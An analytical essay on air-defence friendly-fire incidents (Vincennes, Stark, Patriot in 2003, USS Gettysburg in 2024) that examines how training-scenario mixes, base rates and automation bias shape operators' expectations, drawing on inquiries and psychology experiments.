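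Fogarty's report also gives simpler explanations. The coordinator may have read out only the range, and his listeners may have taken it for height. When the airliner was 12 nautical miles away, it was at 12,370 feet, so a falling count of miles could easily have sounded like a descent in thousands of feet. He may also have confused the two figures on his display. Either mistake could have happened without anyone expecting an attack, although expecting one could have kept others from noticing the mistake.

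Faulty memory probably explains the figure of 7,800 feet. The wrecked airliner fell through that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, and Fogarty concluded that one operator had misremembered this reading as an earlier one. But this mistake doesn't explain reports of a descent before the launch. Three other crew members supported the coordinator's account, but the investigators could not tell whether they had reached it independently.

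The reviewers disagreed about how much the error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was approaching from a military airfield, had not answered any warning and left the captain very little time. He also thought the F-14 label probably made little difference, since the crew had already designated the track as assumed hostile.

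The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, saw the same aircraft. Two of them took it for a regular passenger flight, and their captain judged that it was no threat, partly because of how far away it would pass. But Sides was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading for it, so their judgement isn't good evidence that the crew had trained better.

### What Vincennes had practised

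The inquiry's list of exercises is the most detailed public evidence of what any of these crews had practised. In February 1988, the crew of Vincennes defended against shore-launched Silkworm missiles, terrorist aircraft, small boats and swimmers in a simulated escort mission. In April they practised against air strikes, more Silkworms and fast patrol boats, but left early because the Navy sent the ship to the Gulf at short notice. They also missed two other Middle East exercises that normally came before such a deployment, for the same reason.

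Nearly everything on the list is an attacker, but the list gives the purpose of each exercise and does not record every aircraft in the sky. In one exercise, a mock air strike near Subic Bay in the Philippines on 9 May, the crew had to distinguish the attackers from US Air Force jets on a different exercise and from normal traffic around a nearby air base. The inquiry does not report how well they did. They presumably knew that a strike was coming, whereas on 3 July they had to decide whether there was an attack at all.

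Fogarty judged the crew adequately trained, but he also recommended that if the Navy had to fight among airliners, "we must train to that environment". He proposed that in live missile exercises, some target drones could fly like airliners, with the right IFF codes, close to simulated attackers. Or the pilots who normally play the enemy could play airliners. The proposal suggests that such exercises were not routine, though Fogarty did not say so directly. He also asked the Navy to review how it trained Aegis operators to use their IFF equipment. That training is more directly relevant to the documented cause of the F-14 report than the mix of tracks is.

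Daily work in the Gulf may have reinforced crews' expectation that an aircraft would be military. Between 2 June and 2 July, US ships there issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Yet in a single week that July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one regional control centre. The challenges did not reflect overall traffic, because crews had reason to challenge only aircraft that already looked suspicious. But a crew that learned from them could easily conclude that any aircraft worth challenging was military.

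The arrival briefing discussed commercial traffic only in general terms. The crew had an airline timetable, and the identification supervisor looked at it when the track appeared, but it was less useful because the flight had departed late. One officer stood up and called out that the track might be a commercial aircraft. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge him, but the crew did not pursue the possibility.

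The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the announced changes included new displays and psychological testing of Aegis operators. The Navy also began a research programme on decision-making under stress.

### USS Gettysburg and the returning jets

In December 2024, Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group. The group was fighting Houthi forces, who were attacking ships in the Red Sea from Yemen. The Navy published a heavily redacted, 152-page investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the night of the shootdown from it, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds details of the equipment faults and a Navy briefing.

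On the evening of 21 December, the carrier's jets attacked targets in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Navy expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence. Gettysburg's captain was surprised by the change and called his superiors about it. His ship had not taken part in planning the strike, and the air defence plan for the carrier's aircraft had not reached every unit involved.

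As the jets returned, several sources of information failed at once. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser's IFF sometimes left old replies on the screen, failed to show encrypted replies, or gave data that did not match the shared tracks. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

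People on Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the watch had also changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know the IFF was malfunctioning. The friendly jets appeared to them as unknown contacts.

Early on 22 December local time, shortly before midnight GMT, Gettysburg's crew mistook an F/A-18 approaching the carrier for an anti-ship cruise missile and fired at it. The pilot and weapons officer saw the ship's missile turn towards them and ejected just before it struck. Gettysburg then fired at a second F/A-18, which was also coming in to land. The jet's crew accelerated and considered ejecting, but the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and fell into the sea. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

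Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire.

The investigators attributed the error partly to "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, which made a missing IFF reply look like stronger evidence than it was. The crew therefore had false expectations about their own systems as well as the enemy. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that people throughout the chain of command relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

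### Two days together

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of integrated training between the cruiser and the strike group as a contributing factor to the 2024 shootdown. It also lists a lack of cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser did not challenge a mistaken judgement firmly enough.

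Gettysburg and Truman deployed together but spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart. The cruiser operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Ships practise together at sea during a group sail, and one strike group official told investigators that he or she "would have liked to have a group sail longer than two days". The official said the group had to move down a list of tasks and never had the chance to find that something did not work and try another way.

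These findings concern how much the ships practised together, not what the crew practised. The Navy's summary and the press accounts do not describe the simulator scenarios or the exercises that certified the ship for deployment, and they do not show whether the crew had ever practised the return of friendly jets after an attack, with or without working IFF. This missing detail is not evidence that the scenarios were clean.

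With more time together, Gettysburg's crew would probably have seen how the carrier's jets normally returned, and both ships could have found gaps in their communications before anyone was firing missiles. But a longer exercise with working equipment might also have strengthened the belief that friendly jets always appear as friendly. To weaken that belief, IFF would have had to fail during the exercise, either deliberately or by accident.

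A better handover might have helped as much as better scenarios. Several members of the crew knew from experience that IFF was unreliable, but the people on watch did not know about the fault that night. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem turned out to affect other types of ship too. Scenario writers may not have known about it, just as they may not have known about Patriot's errors. The investigators mostly blamed the captain, but also found that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown.

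### How far training explains the three cases

The Gettysburg inquiry blamed training most clearly and found a lack of joint practice, but little has been published about what the training contained, so any claim about clean scenarios is speculation. The Vincennes inquiry gave the best list of exercises and judged the training adequate. The crew had practised against attackers, but the effect on their expectations is an inference. For Stark, the evidence suggests that the crew's assumption came from routine flights and briefings.

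The three crews also needed different practice. Stark's watch had to learn that a familiar aircraft could attack, and the other two crews that an apparent attacker could be harmless. The Vincennes crew should have checked what colleagues said against the automated system, which was right. Gettysburg's crew had to notice that their system was missing information, which they could not have learned from a scenario with perfect data. Simply training crews to fire sooner would have made the Vincennes and Gettysburg mistakes more likely, and training them to distrust the screen would not have helped on Vincennes.

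## How does the mix of training scenarios shape what operators expect?

The watch on Stark expected Iraqi jets to fly past, and the crew of Vincennes expected an attack. The inquiries into the two incidents did not trace those expectations to training scenarios. The argument that scenarios can create such expectations rests mainly on decision theory and on experiments in which students looked for targets on a screen or used infrared guns to shoot at actors. Very little of the research involved air defence crews.

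From the mix of training scenarios, operators could learn how often tracks are hostile, how much evidence to require before firing, which patterns to recognise, how quickly to respond and how far to trust the system's label. A course that corrects one of these could leave the others unchanged.

### How much evidence should an operator require?

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence. It separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell two kinds of object apart, from the response criterion, which is how much evidence the person requires to choose one kind over the other. Two operators with equal sensitivity will make different mistakes if their criteria differ.

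The theory also gives the best criterion for an operator who wants the lowest average cost. The operator should treat a track as hostile when

P(E | H) / P(E | N) > [P(N) / P(H)] × [C_F / C_M]

- H means that the track is hostile, and N that it is not, because it is friendly, neutral or false.
- E is the evidence about this track, such as its speed, height, IFF reply and label.
- P(E | H) is the probability of seeing that evidence if the track is hostile, and P(E | N) is the same probability if it is not. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence points to an attacker.
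- P(H) and P(N) are the base rates, the shares of all tracks that are hostile and not hostile.
- C_F is the cost of firing at a track that is not hostile, and C_M is the cost of failing to fire at one that is.

The rule comes from comparing the expected losses from firing and from holding fire. Given the evidence, the expected loss from firing is C_F multiplied by the probability that the track is not hostile, and the expected loss from holding fire is C_M multiplied by the probability that it is. Firing is the better choice when its expected loss is smaller, and Bayes' theorem turns that comparison into the formula.

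If half of all tracks are hostile and the two errors are equally bad, the right-hand side equals 1, so the operator should fire whenever the evidence favours an attacker even slightly. If only one track in ten is hostile, the right-hand side equals 9.

An invented example shows the effect of carrying the criterion from one setting into the other. Suppose the evidence on each track adds up to a single score, and the scores for hostile and harmless tracks follow bell curves whose averages are two standard deviations apart. An operator who has learned the best criterion in a trainer where half the tracks are hostile will correctly call 84 per cent of attackers hostile, but will also call 16 per cent of harmless tracks hostile. If the operator keeps that criterion in a sky where 100 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, he or she will treat 143 harmless tracks as hostile and miss 16 attackers. The best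 criterion for the new sky, if the two kinds of error are still equally serious, would reduce the number of harmless tracks treated as hostile to 16 but raise the number of missed attackers to 54.

Many commanders would reject that trade, and the formula can take their objection into account. If missing an attacker were nine times as bad as firing at a harmless track, the right-hand side would fall back to 1 and the criterion learned in the trainer would be exactly right. Training with too many attackers therefore need not produce bad decisions, but it does when nobody has checked whether the criterion it teaches suits the real base rate and how bad each error really is. Operators may also learn in training how bad each error is. If the scenarios contain few friendly aircraft, trainees have few chances to shoot one down and find out how seriously their instructors take it.

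### What was a missile label worth in 2003?

The base rates in the invasion of Iraq were far more lopsided than one in ten. SpaceNews, citing the Defense Science Board, reported that the coalition launched about 41,000 sorties in 30 days of major combat, while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles. That is more than 4,500 friendly sorties for every missile.

Patriot's real error rates are not public, so this calculation uses invented ones. Suppose the system correctly labels 99 per cent of missiles and mislabels one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile. The table compares the 2003 totals with a trainer that shows equal numbers of missiles and aircraft.

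| | 2003 totals | Trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 9 | 1,000 |
| Friendly aircraft | 41,000 sorties | 1,000 |
| Missiles labelled as missiles | 8.9 | 990 |
| Aircraft labelled as missiles | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of missile labels that are right | about 68% | over 99.9% |

The software performs equally well in both columns, but almost a third of its missile labels are wrong in the first and almost none are in the second.

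By the same numbers, a missile label is 9,900 times as likely to come from a missile as from an aircraft (0.99 divided by 0.0001). If both errors are equally bad, the formula gives a criterion of about 4,600 at the 2003 base rates, so a crew that has only the label should still fire. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is more than about 2.2 times as bad as letting a missile through, the crew should look for more evidence first. In the trainer the criterion is 1, which is so far below 9,900 that checking seems like a waste of time.

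The calculation illustrates how base rates work and is not an estimate of what happened. Some sorties never passed a Patriot radar, while others probably passed several. If only a tenth of the sorties came within range of a radar, about 96 per cent of the missile labels would be right. If the system instead mislabelled one sortie in 1,000, only 18 per cent would be right. The calculation also leaves out ghost tracks, which did not correspond to any sortie. Crews engaged nine missiles and two aircraft, but these figures do not show what share of the labels was right, because they count the tracks that crews fired at and not the labels they saw. SpaceNews mentions a third incident, between the two shootdowns, in which a battery locked on to an American F-16.

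Hardly any crew could have worked out from its own experience how reliable the label was. With about four false labels in a month across all the batteries in the region, most crews would not have seen one. A trainer that reproduced this error rate exactly would show, on average, one mislabelled aircraft for every 10,000 friendly ones, so it would not teach crews to expect the error either.

### Do people learn how often targets appear?

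People readily adjust to how often targets appear. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), in *Signal Probability and Vigilance*, gave five groups the same 40-minute visual task with different proportions of signals, from 2 to 36 per cent. Groups that saw more signals detected a larger share of them but also made more false reports. In earlier experiments, the same two researchers had varied the signal rate during practice. For people who had practised with frequent signals, detections fell more steeply on a later watch where signals were rare.

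More recent work has used visual search, in which people look for a target among similar objects, as an airport screener does. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of trials with a target from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, people missed 30 per cent of targets, up from 7 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This low-prevalence effect concerns missed targets, so it fits a crew like Stark's better than one that fires at a friendly aircraft.

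When targets are rare, people miss more of them but raise fewer false alarms. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, about 140 people found 58 per cent of the targets when half the trials contained one, but only 40 per cent when a tenth did. They also reported a target in about 2 per cent of the empty trials when targets were common, and in 0.4 per cent when they were rare.

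*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity hardly changed, and the small difference could easily have been due to chance. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which may mean that journals published striking results more readily. Fewer than half of the eligible comparisons came with usable data. The average is therefore probably too high, though the direction is consistent. All the comparisons were between rare targets and targets that appeared in roughly half the trials, so applying the results to a trainer in which nearly every track is hostile is an extrapolation.

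Another explanation for the misses is that people's minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, after testing 60 people with targets in 10 per cent or 50 per cent of trials. If they are right, shorter watches would help a bored crew on a quiet night more than a different mix of training scenarios would. But mind wandering does not easily explain why people report more targets that are not there when real ones are common, which is the mistake that leads to friendly fire.

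Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in the criterion when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Without this feedback, in some tasks where people sort objects one at a time, the shift reversed, so that as one kind of object became rarer, people counted more borderline cases as examples of it. A crew on deployment rarely finds out what an unidentified track really was. After weeks with nothing hostile, it might therefore require more evidence before calling a track hostile, or it might start to see threats in tracks it would once have ignored. These experiments do not show which is more likely.

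Air defence also differs from both kinds of experiment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the signals in the older vigilance studies disappeared quickly, while a screener's image stays on the screen until the screener is finished. An air defence track stays on the screen and builds up a history, but the crew may have only a minute to judge it.

### Which patterns do scenarios teach?

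The formula describes what an operator should do, not how an operator thinks. Military textbooks teach officers to list their options, score each one against weighted criteria and choose the best. Hawley and Mares call this method largely a myth when people have to decide in real time. They prefer the psychologist Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model, which describes how experienced people decide quickly.

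In Klein's model, an expert uses cues from the situation to recognise a familiar pattern, which brings to mind an action that worked before. The expert then imagines carrying out the action, using a mental model of how the system works, and either goes ahead or tries another. The expert does not compare several options side by side.

Most crews have never fought a real air battle, so they learn many of their patterns from training scenarios. Suppose the software labels a track an anti-radiation missile, and the track is diving towards the battery and not answering IFF. If every such track in training turned out to be a missile, the crew has learned one pattern for those cues and one action to go with it. A crew that has also met a fighter with a broken transponder, descending to a nearby airfield, has learned two patterns and has a reason to look for what distinguishes them. An operator who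 learned only the missile pattern might still catch a wrong label by imagining the outcome, but only if they know that the software sometimes confuses jets with missiles.

On this account, the variety of scenarios matters more than how often each kind appears. Another hundred correctly labelled missiles would add nothing to the patterns the crew knows, while one memorable mislabelled jet might add a new pattern without noticeably changing the base rate. A crew could also learn the correct base rate and still fail to recognise a kind of error it had never met.

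Hawley and Mares write that training, experience and preconceptions about what the system can do all influence how operators understand a situation. Specialists they interviewed compared the basic Patriot crew certificate to a learner's permit. In their view, a crew at that level can cope when things are what they appear to be, but may struggle when they are not. This is expert judgement, and Hawley and Mares do not report a trial comparing crews that had learned different sets of patterns.

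Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* describes one of the few experiments with air defence personnel, and it supports part of the account. In the simulation facility at Fort Bliss, experienced Patriot personnel, working alone or in pairs, could reach different conclusions about a track when they received the same information in a different order. They kept their first impression if they could explain away the latest item, and otherwise gave that item more weight.

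This resembles scenario fulfilment, the Navy inquiry's explanation for the mistaken reports on Vincennes. It also suggests how training could do harm. A crew that has practised against enemies who imitate friendly aircraft may dismiss late friendly behaviour as imitation and keep its first judgement. But this remains a guess, because the Fort Bliss research varied the order of the information and not the crews' training.

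### When firing becomes a habit

A person can know that a target is friendly and still shoot at it. In *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task*, Wilson, Head and colleagues (2015) studied this with infrared guns and research assistants who played friends and foes. They adapted a laboratory task in which people respond to nearly everything they see and rarely have to hold back.

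In the first experiment, seven students went through the rooms on one floor of a building and shot at anyone wearing a hat. Everyone they met, friend or foe, pointed a gun at them. The students shot 3.6 per cent of the friends when 11 per cent of the people they met were foes, 4.8 per cent when half were, and 23.5 per cent when 89 per cent were. The last figure is uncertain because each student met only four friends in that condition.

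The second experiment was better controlled. Thirteen students stood at a barrier in a corridor while a masked assistant stepped into a doorway every four seconds, for about a second and a half. A cap worn forwards meant friend and backwards meant foe. Each student faced 180 appearances in which 89 per cent were foes and another 180 in which 11 per cent were. They shot 32.7 per cent of the friends when foes were common and 1.2 per cent when foes were rare. The students who fired faster tended to shoot more friends.

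The hats and caps were both unambiguous, so the students probably did not misread them. Wilson and colleagues think that repeated firing made the trigger pull so automatic that the students could not stop it in time. *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task* describes two strategies. People can respond as soon as they look, or check before they respond, and frequent targets reward the faster strategy.

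Firing a Patriot missile is slower than pulling a trigger. It involves several people, who may have a minute instead of a second, so an engagement is unlikely to be a movement that nobody could stop. The comparison fits semi-automatic operation better, where the software recommends a target and the operator approves it. If approving every recommendation was right throughout months of practice, an operator might well start to approve without checking. This is an inference, since the students had no software advising them.

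The experiments also measured the effect of the mix the students were facing at that moment, so they do not show whether the habit would last into a later test with mostly friends. They did not test soldiers either. *Examining cognition in action*, a 2025 study of soldiers, reports that scores on a similar laboratory task predicted performance in simulated shoot/do-not-shoot drills. This makes it more plausible that the same kind of self-control matters for trained people, but the study compared soldiers with one another and did not compare mixes of targets.

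### What can a crew learn from a perfect record?

Besides the base rate, training scenarios teach operators how much to trust the label. Hawley and Mares describe a contradiction in supervisory control. Engineers automate a job because the machine does it better than a person, then leave a person in charge of noticing when the machine is wrong. To notice, the operator needs some idea of how and when the machine fails, which a course made up of clean scenarios doesn't provide.

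A crew that sees no mistakes across many practice tracks can reasonably conclude that errors are uncommon, but not that they never happen. If a system has labelled 300 friendly tracks without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, because a system with that error rate would label all 300 correctly about one time in 20. At the hypothetical rate of one error in 10,000, a crew would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes in 1,000 friendly tracks.

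A long run of correct labels in training can be evidence of how the software behaves in real operations only if the real software produced them. If a scenario writer typed them instead, the trainees may not know, since the symbols on their consoles look the same.

Crews on ordinary watch see large numbers of real friendly aircraft, which should teach them that most tracks are friendly. It would teach them much less about how far to trust a missile label, because they can learn that only when the label appears, and outside a war nearly all of those occasions are simulated. A crew could therefore know that most tracks are friendly and still greatly overestimate how reliable the label is. None of the search and shooting experiments tested this, because none gave people an automated label to rely on.

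### Can a briefing undo the expectation?

In war, crews also receive intelligence about the enemy, the day's flight plans and rules of engagement, and any of these could correct a false impression from their training. After the 2003 shootdowns, Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, told SpaceNews that commanders should tell Patriot crews which aircraft were likely to fly over them.

Tai, Grange and Honey (2026), in *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, tested whether an accurate warning is enough to correct expectations formed in training. They had 48 students play firefighters in a virtual burning building with 25 gas cylinders. The students had to find and remove the explosive ones, which differed from the harmless ones only in width, and then rescue a trapped person. Half the students trained with an average of two explosive cylinders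 and half with an average of six. Before the test, the researchers told them truthfully whether to expect far fewer explosive cylinders, far more or a similar number.

Students who had trained with six explosives and then faced two removed more harmless cylinders than students who had trained with two all along. They had heard that there would be far fewer explosives, but they kept acting as if there were many. Among the students who faced six in the test, earlier training made no difference. Nearly everyone found nearly all the explosives, so the experiment could not show whether training with few hazards leads people to miss some later. An alarm and the threat of an explosion did not change the pattern, though they raised only the students' own ratings of pressure, not their heart rates.

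Removing a harmless cylinder took only a little time, while missing an explosive one could end the trial. By the formula, this imbalance justifies removing cylinders on weak evidence. It doesn't explain why the groups differed, because both faced the same consequences.

Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles a crew training against many attackers and then deploying among friendly aircraft. But it had only 12 students in each combination of training and test, and the instruction "far fewer" is vague. Feedback during the test might also have corrected the students, but they received none. Tai and colleagues cite earlier work in which telling people that targets were extremely rare (about 3 per cent, for example) did reduce false alarms, but also made them miss more targets. A briefing that gives a number might therefore work better than a general warning.

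Direct experience seems to work faster. Tai and colleagues describe a study in which people's response times adjusted to a new rate after about ten targets, although other recent evidence suggests it can take longer. A trainer can present ten attackers in a single simulated battle. Iraq launched only nine ballistic missiles in the whole 2003 war, so crews would have had almost no chance to adjust to real ones.

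Rules of engagement can help prevent mistaken firing without changing what operators expect. If the rules require permission from headquarters or confirmation from a second source before firing, an operator who expects too many attackers is less able to act on that expectation. This protection is weakest in self-defence, where the rules usually leave the decision to the crew. Investigators accepted that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in perceived self-defence.

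Briefings can also create the wrong expectation. On Vincennes, intelligence about F-14s and a possible holiday attack made a hostile aircraft seem more likely than it was. On Stark, a warning about mistaken attacks did little to change what the crew expected after nine months of harmless flights, as the students' behaviour would suggest.

### Would trained crews behave like students?

Expertise does not appear to protect people from the effects of target frequency. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals (radiologists and airport security officers). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also mentions that drivers notice road hazards less often when hazards are rare, and describes the effect as hard to reduce.

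These professionals differ from air defence crews in where their expectations come from. Radiologists get their sense of how rare cancer is from thousands of real scans, while crews get their sense of what an attack looks like mostly from simulation. Crews know that simulators are meant to give them targets to engage, and they may keep one set of expectations for the simulator and another for real duty. The firefighting experiment can't rule this out, because it trained and tested participants in the same virtual building.

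The question has long been open. Greitzer and Andrews (2008), in *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification*, argued that training people to tell friend from foe must teach them to resist false expectations as well as to recognise equipment. Their paper set out a research agenda and did not test any method. None of the experiments described here trained air defence crews on different mixes of friendly and hostile tracks and then compared their decisions in the same battle.

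Tai and colleagues suggest regularly varying the number of hazards during training, because earlier search experiments found that old expectations have less influence when rates change. For a missile crew, that would mean some simulated battles with many attackers, some with few and some with none. A crew trained this way would at least have practised ending a battle without firing.

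## Does practising surprises and automation failures help?

The experiments on how often targets appear left out the automated system that labels a target before the operator judges it. Other psychologists have studied such automation by exposing trainees to an automated aid's mistakes during practice, then testing whether they catch the next one. Most of these studies used engineering students running an imaginary spacecraft, and a related set of experiments surprised airline pilots in flight simulators. Practice helped, sometimes a great deal, but mainly against the kind of failure the trainees had already experienced.

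An automated aid can miss a problem or give wrong advice. Psychologists call it an omission error when an operator who relies on the aid misses the problem too, and a commission error when the operator follows the wrong advice. In air defence, an operator would make an omission error by overlooking an attacker that the system has not flagged. Patriot crews made commission errors in 2003 when they fired at friendly jets because the system had labelled them as missiles.

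### Missed alarms and wrong advice

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, taught 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system. Software kept the cabin's oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps to repair it. The students could check the aid by opening displays of tank levels, gas flows and recent trends, but each display closed after ten seconds. They also had to write down a reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, so they had to fit any checking around other work.

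The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to check it. During practice, the aid handled all ten faults correctly for half the students, but gave the other half no alarm for two of the ten. All the students then worked for 100 minutes, and the aid handled nine faults correctly but missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 per cent overlooked that fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced missed alarms in practice. Each group had only about a dozen people, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

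The aid missed another fault soon afterwards, and this time the two groups did about equally well, with 22 and 18 per cent overlooking it. The first group had learned from one miss during the test what the second had learned in practice. The training's advantage was that the second group made its first mistake where it had no consequences. This could be the whole benefit for an air defence crew, whose first mistake on a real deployment may lead to the loss of an aircraft.

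The aid misdiagnosed the last fault in the test, and 74 per cent of the students followed its diagnosis. Those who had practised with missed alarms did no better than the others. The practice had made them look at the displays more often while everything seemed normal, about 19 times a minute instead of 14, but it had not made them check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly.

The same Berlin group had earlier tried the reverse, exposing trainees to wrong diagnoses in practice. Afterwards, these trainees checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only received a warning. But Bahner and colleagues report that they did not watch the displays any more closely while the aid was silent. The second finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it would be weak evidence by itself.

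A later experiment with 45 people supports this. They practised for three and a half hours with an aid that was fully reliable, prone to missing faults or prone to misdiagnosing them, and a week later they all faced both kinds of failure. People who had practised with missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Overall, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults.

| Failure met in practice | Later test | Result | Nearest equivalent in air defence |
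|---|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms | Missed alarm | 18% overlooked the fault, against 80% with a warning only | An attacker the system has not flagged |
| Missed alarms | Wrong diagnosis | No benefit | A friendly jet labelled as a missile |
| Wrong diagnoses | Correct diagnoses | More thorough checking | Checking hostile labels |
| Wrong diagnoses | Periods with no alarm | No extra monitoring | Watching a quiet screen |

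On this evidence, practising with one kind of fault doesn't teach crews to be sceptical of the system in general. A crew that practised with tracks dropping off the screen would probably learn to watch for missing attackers but still trust the system when it labelled a track as a missile. Bahner and colleagues argue that operators need to experience failures of each of the aid's main functions during training, which for Patriot would include detection, classification and identification.

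### One wrong diagnosis

The strongest evidence on wrong advice comes from *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), in which 88 engineering students did a newer version of the spacecraft task. The students first learned to find faults without any aid and had to pass a test. In the main session, the aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start, then 5 or 20 correct ones, then a wrong one at the end. For the other half, the wrong diagnosis at the end was the first.

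At the end, nine of the 44 students who had not met a wrong diagnosis before followed the aid (about 20 per cent), compared with two of the 44 who had (5 per cent). Only 11 students followed the aid in total, so if three or four of them had decided differently, the result could easily have looked like chance. The earlier failure came during the same session, not in a separate training course, so the experiment tests recent experience as much as training.

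Reichenbach and colleagues found that a longer run of correct advice did not reliably make people more careless, although they had expected it to. Of the 22 students who saw five correct diagnoses and no earlier mistake, six followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with three of the 22 who saw 20. This suggests that whether a crew has ever seen the automation make a mistake may matter more than how many correct labels the crew has seen, at least over a couple of hours.

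*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this field, is much less hopeful. It concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which occurs in beginners and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because training can make an error rarer without preventing it. Two students in the Berlin experiment still followed the aid after it had already misled them once. Even rare errors like theirs would matter greatly to a commander whose weapon can destroy an aircraft in seconds.

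### Looking without seeing

Making operators check more may not be enough to prevent automation bias. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, 11 students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened every display they needed to prove it wrong. When the researchers stopped the program and asked the students what they had seen, four of the five appeared not to have properly taken in the readings.

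An earlier, larger experiment with the spacecraft task had produced the same puzzle. When the aid misdiagnosed a fault, 18 of the 42 people using it followed the advice, even though 11 of those 18 had looked at all the relevant readings. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of 14 people working without an aid got it right. People who caught the aid's mistake slowed down once the readings stopped matching the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right.

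An evaluator who notes only that an operator opened the page showing a track's speed and height can't tell whether the operator understood the numbers. A better test would be to ask the operator what the speed was and whether a missile could fly that slowly. Drills in which the data always agree with the track's label may make operators less likely to think about the numbers, because they learn to open the page as a step in the procedure and never find anything there that changes their decision. This last point is an inference from the Berlin results, which do not include such drills.

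In the 1990s the psychologist Marvin Cohen and colleagues including Jared Freeman designed training for US naval officers that addressed this part of the problem. Officers had to explain what a track was doing, look for evidence that conflicted with their explanation and say what they would have to assume for it to hold. An operator who has to explain aloud why an incoming "missile" is flying at the speed of a jet can't easily overlook that speed. The spacecraft experiments changed what trainees had experienced but did not teach them such a method.

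### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

Airline pilots regularly practise engine failures, stalls and other emergencies in simulators. Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA's Ames Research Center, and the pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams studied why crews who had passed this training sometimes failed to use it in real accidents. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that they tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots, who all responded correctly when emergencies from their training were presented in the usual way. The pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when they then faced the same emergencies in circumstances they had not practised.

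The experiment compared two tests, not two kinds of training, so it shows a problem but not how to fix it. It is still evidence against relying on certification results. These pilots would have had perfect scores when the emergency was presented in the usual way, but those scores were a poor guide to how they would cope when the same emergency took another form. Geven's explanation was that ordinary drills give no practice in recognising the emergency, because the trainee already knows which one is coming. A Patriot crew in a clean scenario likewise gets no practice in working out whether an apparently hostile track is really hostile.

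A Dutch experiment then compared training methods. Twenty airline pilots learned to fly a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, which most of them did not know well. Over about half an hour, they practised 14 short flights in which an engine or the rudder failed. All had the same kinds of failure and the same advice on handling them, but the order of the failures and the amount of warning differed between pilots.

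Pilots in the predictable group heard in advance what would fail and what to do about it, then repeated nearly identical flights. The unpredictable group's flights came in pairs. Pilots heard only that something would go wrong before the first flight, and afterwards the instructors explained the failure and let them try again. The instructors also mixed up the types of failure and varied the wind, the visibility, which engine failed and when.

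For the main test, the pilots took off from a new airport. One engine slowly lost more than half its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised both failures, but only separately. None of the practice flights had included a landing, although every pilot had landed with the rudder fixed in position in a skills test beforehand. Nine of the ten pilots in the unpredictable group landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the predictable group. Of the other eight in the predictable group, four came down elsewhere and four lost control. Three pilots in that group added power as the aircraft began to roll, which makes that aircraft roll further.

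The difference is remarkably large for half an hour's practice, but the pilots were not assigned to groups completely at random, because the researchers moved three of them to balance experience. The unpredictable training also combined less warning, more varied flights and a mixed order, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. A trainer who copied only the surprise and ran it the same way each time might get much less from it.

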